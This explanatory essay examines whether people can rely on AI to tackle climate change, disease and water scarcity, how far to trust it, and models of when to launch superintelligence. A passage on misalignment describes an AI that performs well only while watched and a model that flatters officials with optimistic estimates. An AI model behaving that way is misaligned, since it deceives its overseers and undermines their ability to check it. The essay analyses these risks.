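# Relying on AI to Stabilise Climate, Disease and Resource Scarcity, and the Risk of Trusting It Too Much

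## What does it mean to rely on AI for a shared problem?

Climate change, pandemics and water shortages are shared problems because their harm crosses borders and solving them requires many parties to act. Many people hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will help where governments have struggled. The modest hope is for better tools, such as more accurate flood forecasts or faster drug discovery. A more ambitious hope is that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might get humanity through dangers it has failed to handle on its own. Both involve relying on AI, which means acting on a system's answers or actions without redoing the work. How wise that is depends on which part of the problem people hand over and whether they trust the system about as much as it deserves.

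### Why shared problems are hard

A new virus is a hard problem because someone has to find a vaccine. But many shared problems stay hard after someone has found the remedy, because everyone may know what to do and still prefer that someone else pay for it.

Economists describe a stable climate as a public good because no country can be excluded from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's. A fishery or an aquifer (a body of underground water) is a common-pool resource. It is just as hard to keep users out of, but taking from it uses it up, so when one farmer pumps water, less is left for the neighbours. Both tempt people to free ride, that is, to enjoy the benefit while leaving others to do what is needed to protect it. The climate economist Nordhaus (2015) considers this temptation the fundamental reason countries have struggled to agree on large cuts in emissions.

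A laboratory game makes the arithmetic plain. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, four players each start with 20 units of money and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A unit in the pot therefore becomes 1.6 units for the group, but only 0.4 of a unit comes back to the player who gave it. If each player gives everything or nothing, the results look like this (the paper works out the top row, and the others follow from the same rule):

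| How many of the other three give | A player who gives 20 ends with | A player who keeps 20 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 units more by keeping than by giving. A player who cares only about money will therefore keep, whatever the others do. Four such players finish with 20 units each, but they would have had 32 each if they had all given. Game theorists call this a multi-party prisoner's dilemma.

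Real people don't play the game quite so selfishly. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punish free riders heavily, even when punishing costs them money and brings them no material benefit. Countries find it harder to punish free riders, because under international law a majority of countries cannot make the rest pay their share.

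Two treaties show how much the details of an agreement matter. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions as first designed, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth of world emissions, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Montreal Protocol, which regulated the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy the ozone layer, was much more successful. The economist Scott Barrett credits its design, which, once enough countries had signed, imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, finds this plausible but incomplete, and he seems right. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes while fossil fuels at the time did not, so a strict treaty on greenhouse gases would have cost its members far more.

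If cheap substitutes make treaties easier, an AI that invents them might too, but in the game the invention would have to raise the multiplier a long way. Each player gets back a quarter of the multiplied pot, so a player gains by giving only when the multiplier exceeds four. If an invention raised it from 1.6 to 3, universal giving would leave everyone with 60 units, but a lone free rider would get 65. At a multiplier of 5, the temptation to free ride disappears, because a player gets 100 for giving along with everyone else and 95 for holding back. A better remedy therefore makes cooperation more valuable long before it removes the incentive to free ride. The dilemma goes away only when the remedy is so cheap that each country wants it for its own sake.

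An AI might also supply information, but whether that helps depends on what is blocking the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes coordination problems, where people fail because they lack information, from collective action problems, where their interests conflict. Two friends who agreed to meet at the cathedral but went to different ones can solve their problem with a phone call. When countries disagree about who should cut emissions, sharing information doesn't remove the conflict.

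Sometimes, however, information changes the interests themselves. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a case in which warming beyond a known threshold, say 2°C, would be catastrophic. The world can stay below it only if the large emitters cut emissions. A large emitter that is confident enough that others will cut then has a selfish reason to do the same, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. But Barrett and Dannenberg showed that the dilemma returns when the parties are unsure where the threshold lies. A forecasting system that located the threshold precisely could help countries agree, provided that all of them believed it.

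Free riding also happens between generations, and better information can't prevent it. Nordhaus points out that the present generation enjoys the benefits of high emissions while later generations suffer the harm. Later generations can't bargain with the present one, however good the forecast of their losses.

### The four parts of a shared problem

Solving any shared problem has four parts: knowing what is happening, inventing a remedy, agreeing who pays, and carrying the remedy out. These parts look roughly as follows for climate, disease and water.

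| | Climate | Disease | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening | Tracking emissions; forecasting heat and floods | Spotting an outbreak early; predicting its spread | Estimating what an aquifer holds and who is pumping it |
| Inventing a remedy | Cheaper batteries; new ways to capture carbon | Vaccines, drugs and tests | Cheaper desalination; crops that need less water |
| Agreeing who pays | Dividing the cuts, and their cost, among countries | Funding and sharing out doses | Setting each user's quota |
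| Carrying it out | Building power lines; closing coal plants | Vaccinating people | Fixing pipes; metering wells; fining those who overdraw |

An AI could help with every cell of this table, but more with some than others. Knowing and inventing are largely intellectual work on data, which is the kind of work AI systems do. In negotiations, an AI could estimate what a proposal would cost each side, draft compromises, or check afterwards whether a country kept its commitments. It could not consent on a country's behalf unless the country had given it that power. When a remedy is carried out, an AI could schedule a power grid or route vaccine shipments, but people would still have to lay the cable, and villagers would still have to let the vaccinators in.

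Shared problems also differ in how many parties must take part, and Barrett, as Anomaly recounts, sorts global public goods this way. Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country. Slowing climate change takes most of the large emitters, though Monaco could stay out without much effect. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the effort fails if the virus survives in even one. Inventing a remedy is often like deflecting an asteroid, since one laboratory with a very good AI system might find a vaccine for the whole world. Putting the remedy to use is usually more like slowing climate change or eradicating polio. This is a reason to expect AI to bring a good deal of progress on finding remedies and much less on getting everyone to use them.

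### Five kinds of reliance

People can also hand work to an AI in quite different ways. Imagine a single aquifer beneath two dry countries.

1. *A measuring or forecasting tool.* A model estimates how much water is left, and officials plan the year's pumping around the estimate.
2. *A researcher.* An AI designs a membrane that would make desalination cheap, and engineers build it and try it.
3. *An adviser.* An AI recommends how the two countries should divide the water, and ministers decide whether to accept.
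4. *A decision maker.* An AI opens and shuts the pumps itself, within whatever limits the two governments have set.
5. *A rescuer expected in the future.* Both governments go on pumping too much, because they expect that some later, far more capable AI will find a way to refill the aquifer or do without it.

The further down this list one goes, the harder it gets to find out in time that the AI was wrong. Officials can check the estimate by drilling a test well, and the membrane by measuring whether salt gets through. Advice is harder to check because the ministers will never see how the division they turned down would have worked out. When an AI controls the pumps, its mistakes affect the water before any human has reviewed them. The AI rescuer doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it, and the water table keeps falling in the meantime.

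One kind of reliance can also gradually become another, sometimes without anyone choosing it. If a treaty ties each country's quota to the model's estimate of the remaining water, a tool used to measure the water in effect sets the quotas too.

### Trust, and too much or too little of it

Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories that predates chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust usually leads to it, but not always. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to engage it. A ministry may also rely on a flood forecast it doubts because it has no other.

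Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Their review gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

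Trust should be right in its overall level and also specific, in Lee and See's terms, to the function and the moment. A model might predict tomorrow's rain well and the rainfall of 2060 badly, so somebody who trusts it equally on both trusts it too much or too little on at least one. This is a bigger worry with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, than with autopilots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that a system that can talk about anything creates the illusion that it is competent at everything.

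In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation, and researchers still use their terms. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, though in discussions of AI policy the word often means malicious use. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people working alongside the machine, who are left to do whatever it doesn't cover.

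Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even in an accurate system when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose a region has a real outbreak in one week out of a thousand, and a warning system catches every outbreak but also raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. In a thousand weeks, it will give about ten false alarms for one true one, so health officials may learn to ignore it from experience rather than out of stubbornness.

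Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as one of several causes of overreliance, which can involve accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision that one shouldn't have. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to see the flaw. Because overreliance can occur even when people have the relevant knowledge, having an expert check the output won't always prevent it.

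### Incompetence and misalignment

An AI system can fail to deserve trust because it is bad at the task, which is incompetence. It can also be good at the task and pursue the wrong thing, which is misalignment. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves the goals and interests of the people it affects.)

A patient may doubt a surgeon's skill, or doubt that the operation is for the patient's benefit. Lee and See distinguish a trusted party's ability from its benevolence, meaning how well its motives match those of the person who trusts it, and from its integrity, meaning how well it keeps to acceptable principles. For machines, they replace benevolence with "purpose", which is what the designer built the machine to do. That works well for an autopilot, which has no aims apart from its designer's, but less well for a system that gets its behaviour from training, because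 training may produce behaviour that the designers did not intend.

Suppose that the model of the shared aquifer overstates how much water is left. If the cause is incompetence, say because too few wells supplied data, new wells will expose the error and more data will probably reduce it. But the model may instead have learned to give officials good news, which requires no malicious intent. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a tendency in language models to be overly agreeable and reinforce users' existing beliefs. A model with that tendency could match the data from every test well and still give overly optimistic estimates where nobody could check them.

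Incompetence and misalignment call for different checks. The main check against incompetence is a track record. This involves testing the system on cases with known answers, publishing its margins of error, keeping a second method running, and using the system only in conditions in which it did well. A track record is much weaker evidence against misalignment, because a capable system with aims of its own could have every reason to perform well while people are watching. It makes more sense to ask what the training rewarded and who gains from the errors, to test the system in conditions it can't tell apart from real use, and to limit what it can do before a human has reviewed it. A more capable system is by definition less incompetent, but it isn't necessarily better aligned, and if it is misaligned, its users may find this harder to notice.

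People are likely to confuse trust in an AI's ability with trust in its purpose, because they infer one from the other. Lee and See describe how observers infer how a machine works from its performance, and its purpose from how it works. This is mostly harmless with an autopilot. But if an AI advises two governments on dividing their water, ten years of accurate forecasts would be strong evidence that it can forecast and rather weak evidence about whose interests its advice would serve.

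## Why do some people expect advanced AI to help with global crises?

The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. More intelligence makes discovery faster.
2. Shared problems persist largely because people lack discoveries, such as a vaccine or a cheap way to store electricity.
3. AI could also help people forecast, plan and reach agreements.

If climate change, disease and resource scarcity persist because discoveries are missing, a capable enough AI would relieve them by inventing things. If discoveries aren't what is missing, the hope rests on AI helping people agree to use good inventions that would otherwise go unused.

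The heads of AI companies have made very large claims about what AI could do for the climate and disease. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks and might bring cures for all diseases within ten years, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Knowing a protein's structure helps a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but doesn't show that the molecule will make a patient better. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can help with one step of drug discovery, but rather weak evidence that it can shorten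 the whole process to weeks.

### Does more intelligence speed up discovery?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much more detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecasts cover the five to ten years after such a system arrives.

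His argument about biology starts from the claim that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks the supply of talent limits how many of these discoveries are made, for three reasons. The same few researchers make them again and again, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And successful projects often started small, without massive funding.

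Since many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AIs could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that they would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". It would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to produce this list.

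Ten years would bring 100 years of progress only if AI sped up all progress tenfold, not just the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of all progress and AI speeds up only them, progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the higher number because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries and would speed up with them. This is plausible for laboratory work but more doubtful for what happens in hospitals.

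Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do. The right-hand column gives examples of how they apply to shared problems.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Where it would matter for a shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to wait for people to age |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories without more data | Nobody has metered the wells that draw on an aquifer |
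| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Forecasting the weather on a given day months from now |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials; people's habits; governments | A village refuses a vaccine |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | Taking salt out of seawater requires a minimum amount of energy |

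He expects all these limits except the physical laws to loosen over time. An AI might, for example, develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. He doubts that even a very capable AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are compatible because AI could increase the number of discoveries pursued at once even if each still took years. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, eight of them in trials and review. If an AI eliminated the other four, patients would still wait eight years for the first drug, but ten times as many drugs might then arrive together.

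So a lot depends on whether those eight years can shrink. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports this, since a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Drugs with large effects could get through trials much faster, as the mRNA COVID vaccines did when regulators approved them in nine months. But those vaccines also had an advantage that few drugs will share. In a pandemic, enough people catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine prevents it, whereas Alzheimer's develops over decades.

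Since 2024, Amodei has said more about the conditions for all this, but his timeline has not become less ambitious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already got through the dangers of AI, then discussed those dangers, including hostile AI systems and people who use AI to seize power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that AI would "jam or overload" the system unless governments reformed it. He wants regulators to start deciding now when they would accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests.

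In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the health news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. A month later, he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). But in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

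That forecast is hard to reconcile with his own figure of seven or eight years for the regulatory pipeline. Drugs that end cancer by late 2036 would have to enter the pipeline by 2028 or 2029, unless they qualify for faster approval or the rules change. It also matters that he was selling shares at the time.

Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* reports that drug company executives are unconvinced. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS" and said that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds without any of them producing a working drug on its own. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly thinks Amodei's forecast is unlikely because most of biology remains unmapped and randomised human trials take so long. Leiden's count doesn't refute the forecast, because it covers existing tools and Amodei is describing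 systems that would run the whole research process. Ricks's objection is stronger, because Amodei himself lists data and the speed of the outside world as limits, and a more intelligent system would face them too.

So the first premise is probably true for biology, but the tenfold figure is a guess, and patients would benefit later than researchers would.

### Is discovery what these problems lack?

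Samuel Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026) that the world has understood the causes of climate change and the remedies for decades, and that fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will have held up progress. He grants that AI can improve weather forecasts and perhaps help to find new molecules, but he doesn't think these advances will create the political will to act.

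Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, makes the same point with an imagined conversation. Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, supposes that by 2035 humanity has spent $15 trillion on building a superintelligence. When people ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives, it tells them to decarbonise and repeats research they have already done. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem". He would rather see the United States adopt a broad carbon tax and modernise its electricity grid.

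Friedman wrote the machine's answers himself, so the dialogue can't show that a real superintelligence would have nothing new to offer. Dotson's claim that the technology already exists is truer of electricity and cars than of cement, steel and long flights, where clean alternatives remain expensive or scarce. "Willpower" isn't quite the right word either, because a country may have plenty of it and still hesitate to pay for cuts while its neighbours free ride. But the main point still holds, because a carbon tax is an old idea and most countries that could have a broad one don't.

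The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of a technology from its spread through the economy, and argue that it can spread only as fast as people and institutions change. That change can be slow even when everyone acts in good faith. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

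Amodei concedes much of this. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, because economies are complicated and full of human constraints. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He is most optimistic about distributing AI's health benefits, and thinks perhaps half of them could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

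Some inventions, though, reduce how much cooperation a problem requires. Amodei points out that a one-time malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than a treatment needed after every infection. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease with one or a few releases instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. In Barrett's comparison, this would make malaria less like polio and more like an asteroid. But mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release would alter its neighbours' wildlife, and those neighbours might well object.

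On climate change, he replies that AI-assisted research would make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections would disappear. Solar power is a good test of this because electricity from new solar farms became more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s.

The results partly support Amodei. Dotson himself credits falling costs with making renewable energy one of the fastest growing energy sources in the world. According to Friedman, China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined, and Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewables. Countries that build solar farms because solar power is cheap have little reason to free ride.

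The United States can also build solar farms, but Friedman complains that it still treats modernising its energy system as a partisan issue. Policy matters even now that solar panels are cheap, as UCS modelling cited by Dotson shows. Under current policies, gas would supply most of the extra electricity that American data centres need, but under policies that favour clean energy, sources such as wind and solar could supply most of it. UCS campaigns for such policies, so the exact split warrants some caution.

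Solar power became cheap partly because of political decisions. Governments, notably those of Germany and China, supported it while it was still expensive, and manufacturers cut their costs largely by making more panels. The low price later made the politics easier. An AI that found a much better material for solar cells might shorten this process, but somebody would still have to pay for the first factories.

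One of Amodei's own observations helps explain the mixed record. He writes that individuals tend to adopt new health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. For example, a household can decide for itself to install solar panels, but a long transmission line needs permission from every district it crosses, even if the electricity it delivers would be cheap.

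### Could AI help people agree?

If the main obstacle is reaching agreement, AI might help with that directly. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools for this. Forethought is mainly concerned with existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, but most of the tools would be just as useful for problems such as water scarcity or emissions.

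Some of the proposed tools would make forecasts. Forethought suggests that an AI with a strong track record could bring different parties' expectations closer together. That would help with disputes over where a dangerous threshold lies, but not over who should pay. There is also some support for the idea that AI can advance the underlying science. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) drew on more than 8,500 publications and found "vast potential" for AI in sustainability research, including research on fresh water and collective decisions. Google DeepMind funded part of the work and employs two of the contributors. The review covers AI as a research method and deliberately excludes its use by governments and companies, so it supports the claim that AI can aid discovery better than the claim that it can help parties agree.

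Forethought also proposes automated negotiation. If two countries share an aquifer, one might accept as little as 40% of the water and the other might let it have as much as 45%, but neither admits this for fear of getting a worse deal. A system that both trusted with this information could find the overlap. It could also search through far more possible treaties than diplomats have time for, and estimate what each coalition would think of them. But each country would still be tempted to lie to the system about its minimum, and there would be no overlap if the first country really wouldn't accept less than 60%.

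Tools that check whether countries keep a treaty seem more promising. Forethought is thinking of treaties that every country would sign if it could trust the others to comply. An AI inspector might examine a sensitive site and reveal only whether the country had broken the rules. In the public goods game from the previous section, a player gains 12 units by keeping their money. Seeing who kept their money doesn't remove that gain, but a fine of 13 units would outweigh it. The inspector makes the fine workable, but the players have to agree to it first, and the free riders have reason to refuse.

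Forethought acknowledges that the same tools could do harm. A small group might use better coordination to gain power over everyone else, and tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace in the way he thinks it will favour health, because in a conflict it can help both sides.

### Which problems fit the argument?

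The premises hold for some problems much better than for others, and even diseases differ a lot.

| Problem | Is a discovery missing? | What else stands in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Yes; researchers still don't know what causes it | Long trials; the price of a new drug |
| A new pandemic | Yes, until someone has a vaccine | Sharing doses; persuading people to take them |
| Malaria | Partly; a single-dose vaccine would help | Reaching remote places; poor health systems |
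| Emissions from electricity | Mostly not | Grids, permits and companies that profit from fossil fuels |
| Emissions from steel and cement | Yes, clean methods that cost no more than dirty ones | Until then, a firm that pays to be clean loses sales to one that doesn't |
| A shared aquifer | Partly; cheap desalination would help | Agreeing on quotas and enforcing them |

Alzheimer's is the best case for the hopeful argument. Countries would each want a drug to prevent the disease in their own citizens, so they could start without a treaty. Steel and cement come next, provided that the new method is cheaper than conventional production, not just cheaper than today's clean methods. For electricity, the most useful discoveries would be those that a single buyer can adopt without waiting for a new power line. The shared aquifer is the hardest case. An AI could measure the water and suggest a fair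 division, but unless desalination became cheap enough to replace pumping, the two governments would still have to make their own farmers pump less.

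## Do other dangers justify building superintelligence sooner?

If superintelligence would protect humanity from plagues, wars and a ruined climate, every year without it leaves people exposed to those dangers. Some people conclude that the world should accept a good deal of risk from AI to get that protection sooner. Whether they are right depends on how large the other dangers are, how quickly AI is becoming safer, and whose survival counts.

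### Background risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction that this debate relies on in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Background risk accumulates each year while the world stays as it is. For example, as *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, simply because there is more time for it to happen. Transition risk is the one-off danger of moving to a new state, and it doesn't depend much on how long the move takes. Somebody crossing a minefield doesn't halve the danger by running twice as fast. (Bostrom's own terms are "state risk" and "step risk".)

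Launching superintelligence would carry a transition risk, but a successful launch might end much of the background risk. The book uses this to make a case for hurrying. Suppose superintelligence and another dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, are both on the way. If superintelligence comes first, it can help people survive nanotechnology. Otherwise, people have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then face superintelligence anyway.

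This argument depends on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it arrives, which Bostrom doubted. Researchers had only recently begun working on how to control it, and more time would probably bring better methods. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading guide to the book, notes that he thought the background risk was low compared with the transition risk from AI. So in 2014 he thought a decade's delay would do little harm and might help a lot.

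### How safe is safe enough?

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) expresses this trade-off as an equation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, though the model is about superintelligent systems. In the model, humanity launches superintelligence once, and the launch either destroys humanity or succeeds and ends all background risk for good. The background chance of extinction is *r* a year, and the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe is *q*. Safety research reduces *q* at a rate of *k* a year.

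To come through, humanity has to survive until the launch at time *t*, and then survive the launch itself. The chance of doing both is

S(t) = e^(−rt) × (1 − q), where q = q₀e^(−kt)

and waiting a little longer changes that chance at the rate

dS/dt = e^(−rt) × [kq − r(1 − q)].

Here *kq* is what humanity gains by waiting, because the launch gets safer. The other term, *r*(1 − *q*), is what it loses, because some other catastrophe might destroy a humanity that would have survived the launch. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when

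q = r / (k + r).

Suppose the risk that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe falls by 10% a year. If the background risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, that threshold rises to about 9%. Humanity should launch eventually however small the background risk is, because any constant risk eventually destroys humanity.

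The acceptable level of risk also depends on who is deciding. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own background risk at 1% a year when humanity's is only 0.1%. It would then have a selfish reason to accept a 9% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

### Is climate change a reason to hurry?

The best-known estimates of the background risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, with nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that his estimate for AI was far higher, at about 10% this century. Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as precise.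 He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

A chance of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 0.001% a year. Putting that into Binder's formula gives the top row of this table. The last column shows how long humanity should wait if a launch today carried a 10% risk. The 10% is Ord's figure, used only for illustration because his estimate covers the whole century.

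| Background danger | Chance per year | Launch when the risk from AI is | Wait if that risk is now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change alone | 0.001% | 0.01% | 69 years |
| Everything in Ord's total except AI | 0.07% | 0.7% | 27 years |
| Binder's lower example | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| Binder's higher example | 1% | 9% | 1 year |

So if the aim is to save humanity from extinction by climate change, superintelligence is worth launching only once the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 in 10,000. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a thousand times higher. Even if his climate estimate were ten times too low, the limit would still be only 1 in 1,000.

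If anything, his estimate now looks too high. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that emissions are heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and that a given amount of carbon is now thought less likely to cause very strong warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to say that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, but it has since narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Ord thinks this lowers the existential risk, because most of it came from the extremes.

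On the other hand, he thinks nuclear risk has gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed. He also worries that language models will make it easier to engineer a pandemic. This complicates the case for hurrying, because AI systems built on the way to superintelligence may themselves raise the background risk.

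Climate change is still a serious problem, but a flood that kills 100,000 people makes no difference in Binder's model because humanity survives it. Arguing for superintelligence as a way to prevent such deaths requires a model that counts individual lives.

### What if only living people count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when launching superintelligence would give them the most years of life. His conclusion is much more favourable to building it quickly than his book was.

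He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk each day is small, but it adds up until the patient dies. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person can stay safe by not playing, whereas about 170,000 people a day would go on dying if no one built superintelligence.

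His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average living person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would mean living for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

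If the risk were 97%, almost everybody would probably die, but a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is such a long time. If people lived only another 60 years after the launch, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the limit would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The limit on tolerable risk would also drop if the later centuries of a long life were worth less than the early years. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom makes only a small allowance for this. He assumes that a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much (before discounting the future), which still gives a limit of about 93%. If it were worth only twice as much, the limit would be 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster economic growth against extinction, also finds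 that the tolerable risk is much lower when people are more averse to risk.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

A 97% limit doesn't mean that humanity should launch at a 97% risk, because it could wait for AI to get safer. Bostrom therefore builds a second model. Call the yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07%). Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk from AI has fallen to

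(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

The table applies this formula to different speeds of safety research.

| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

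Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research is making slow but real progress. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If it achieves nothing, waiting just means that more people die of other causes before the launch, which is why launching immediately can be the best option in the model even at a 95% risk.

Further versions of the model give different numbers but the same general pattern. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. One version splits the wait into two stages. Before the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research, so Bostrom expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system is ready and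 then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ideally, the length of the pause would depend on how the system did in safety tests.

He is more worried about other kinds of pause. If governments paused too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A ban might also drive the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. And if computer chips kept improving during the ban, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended.

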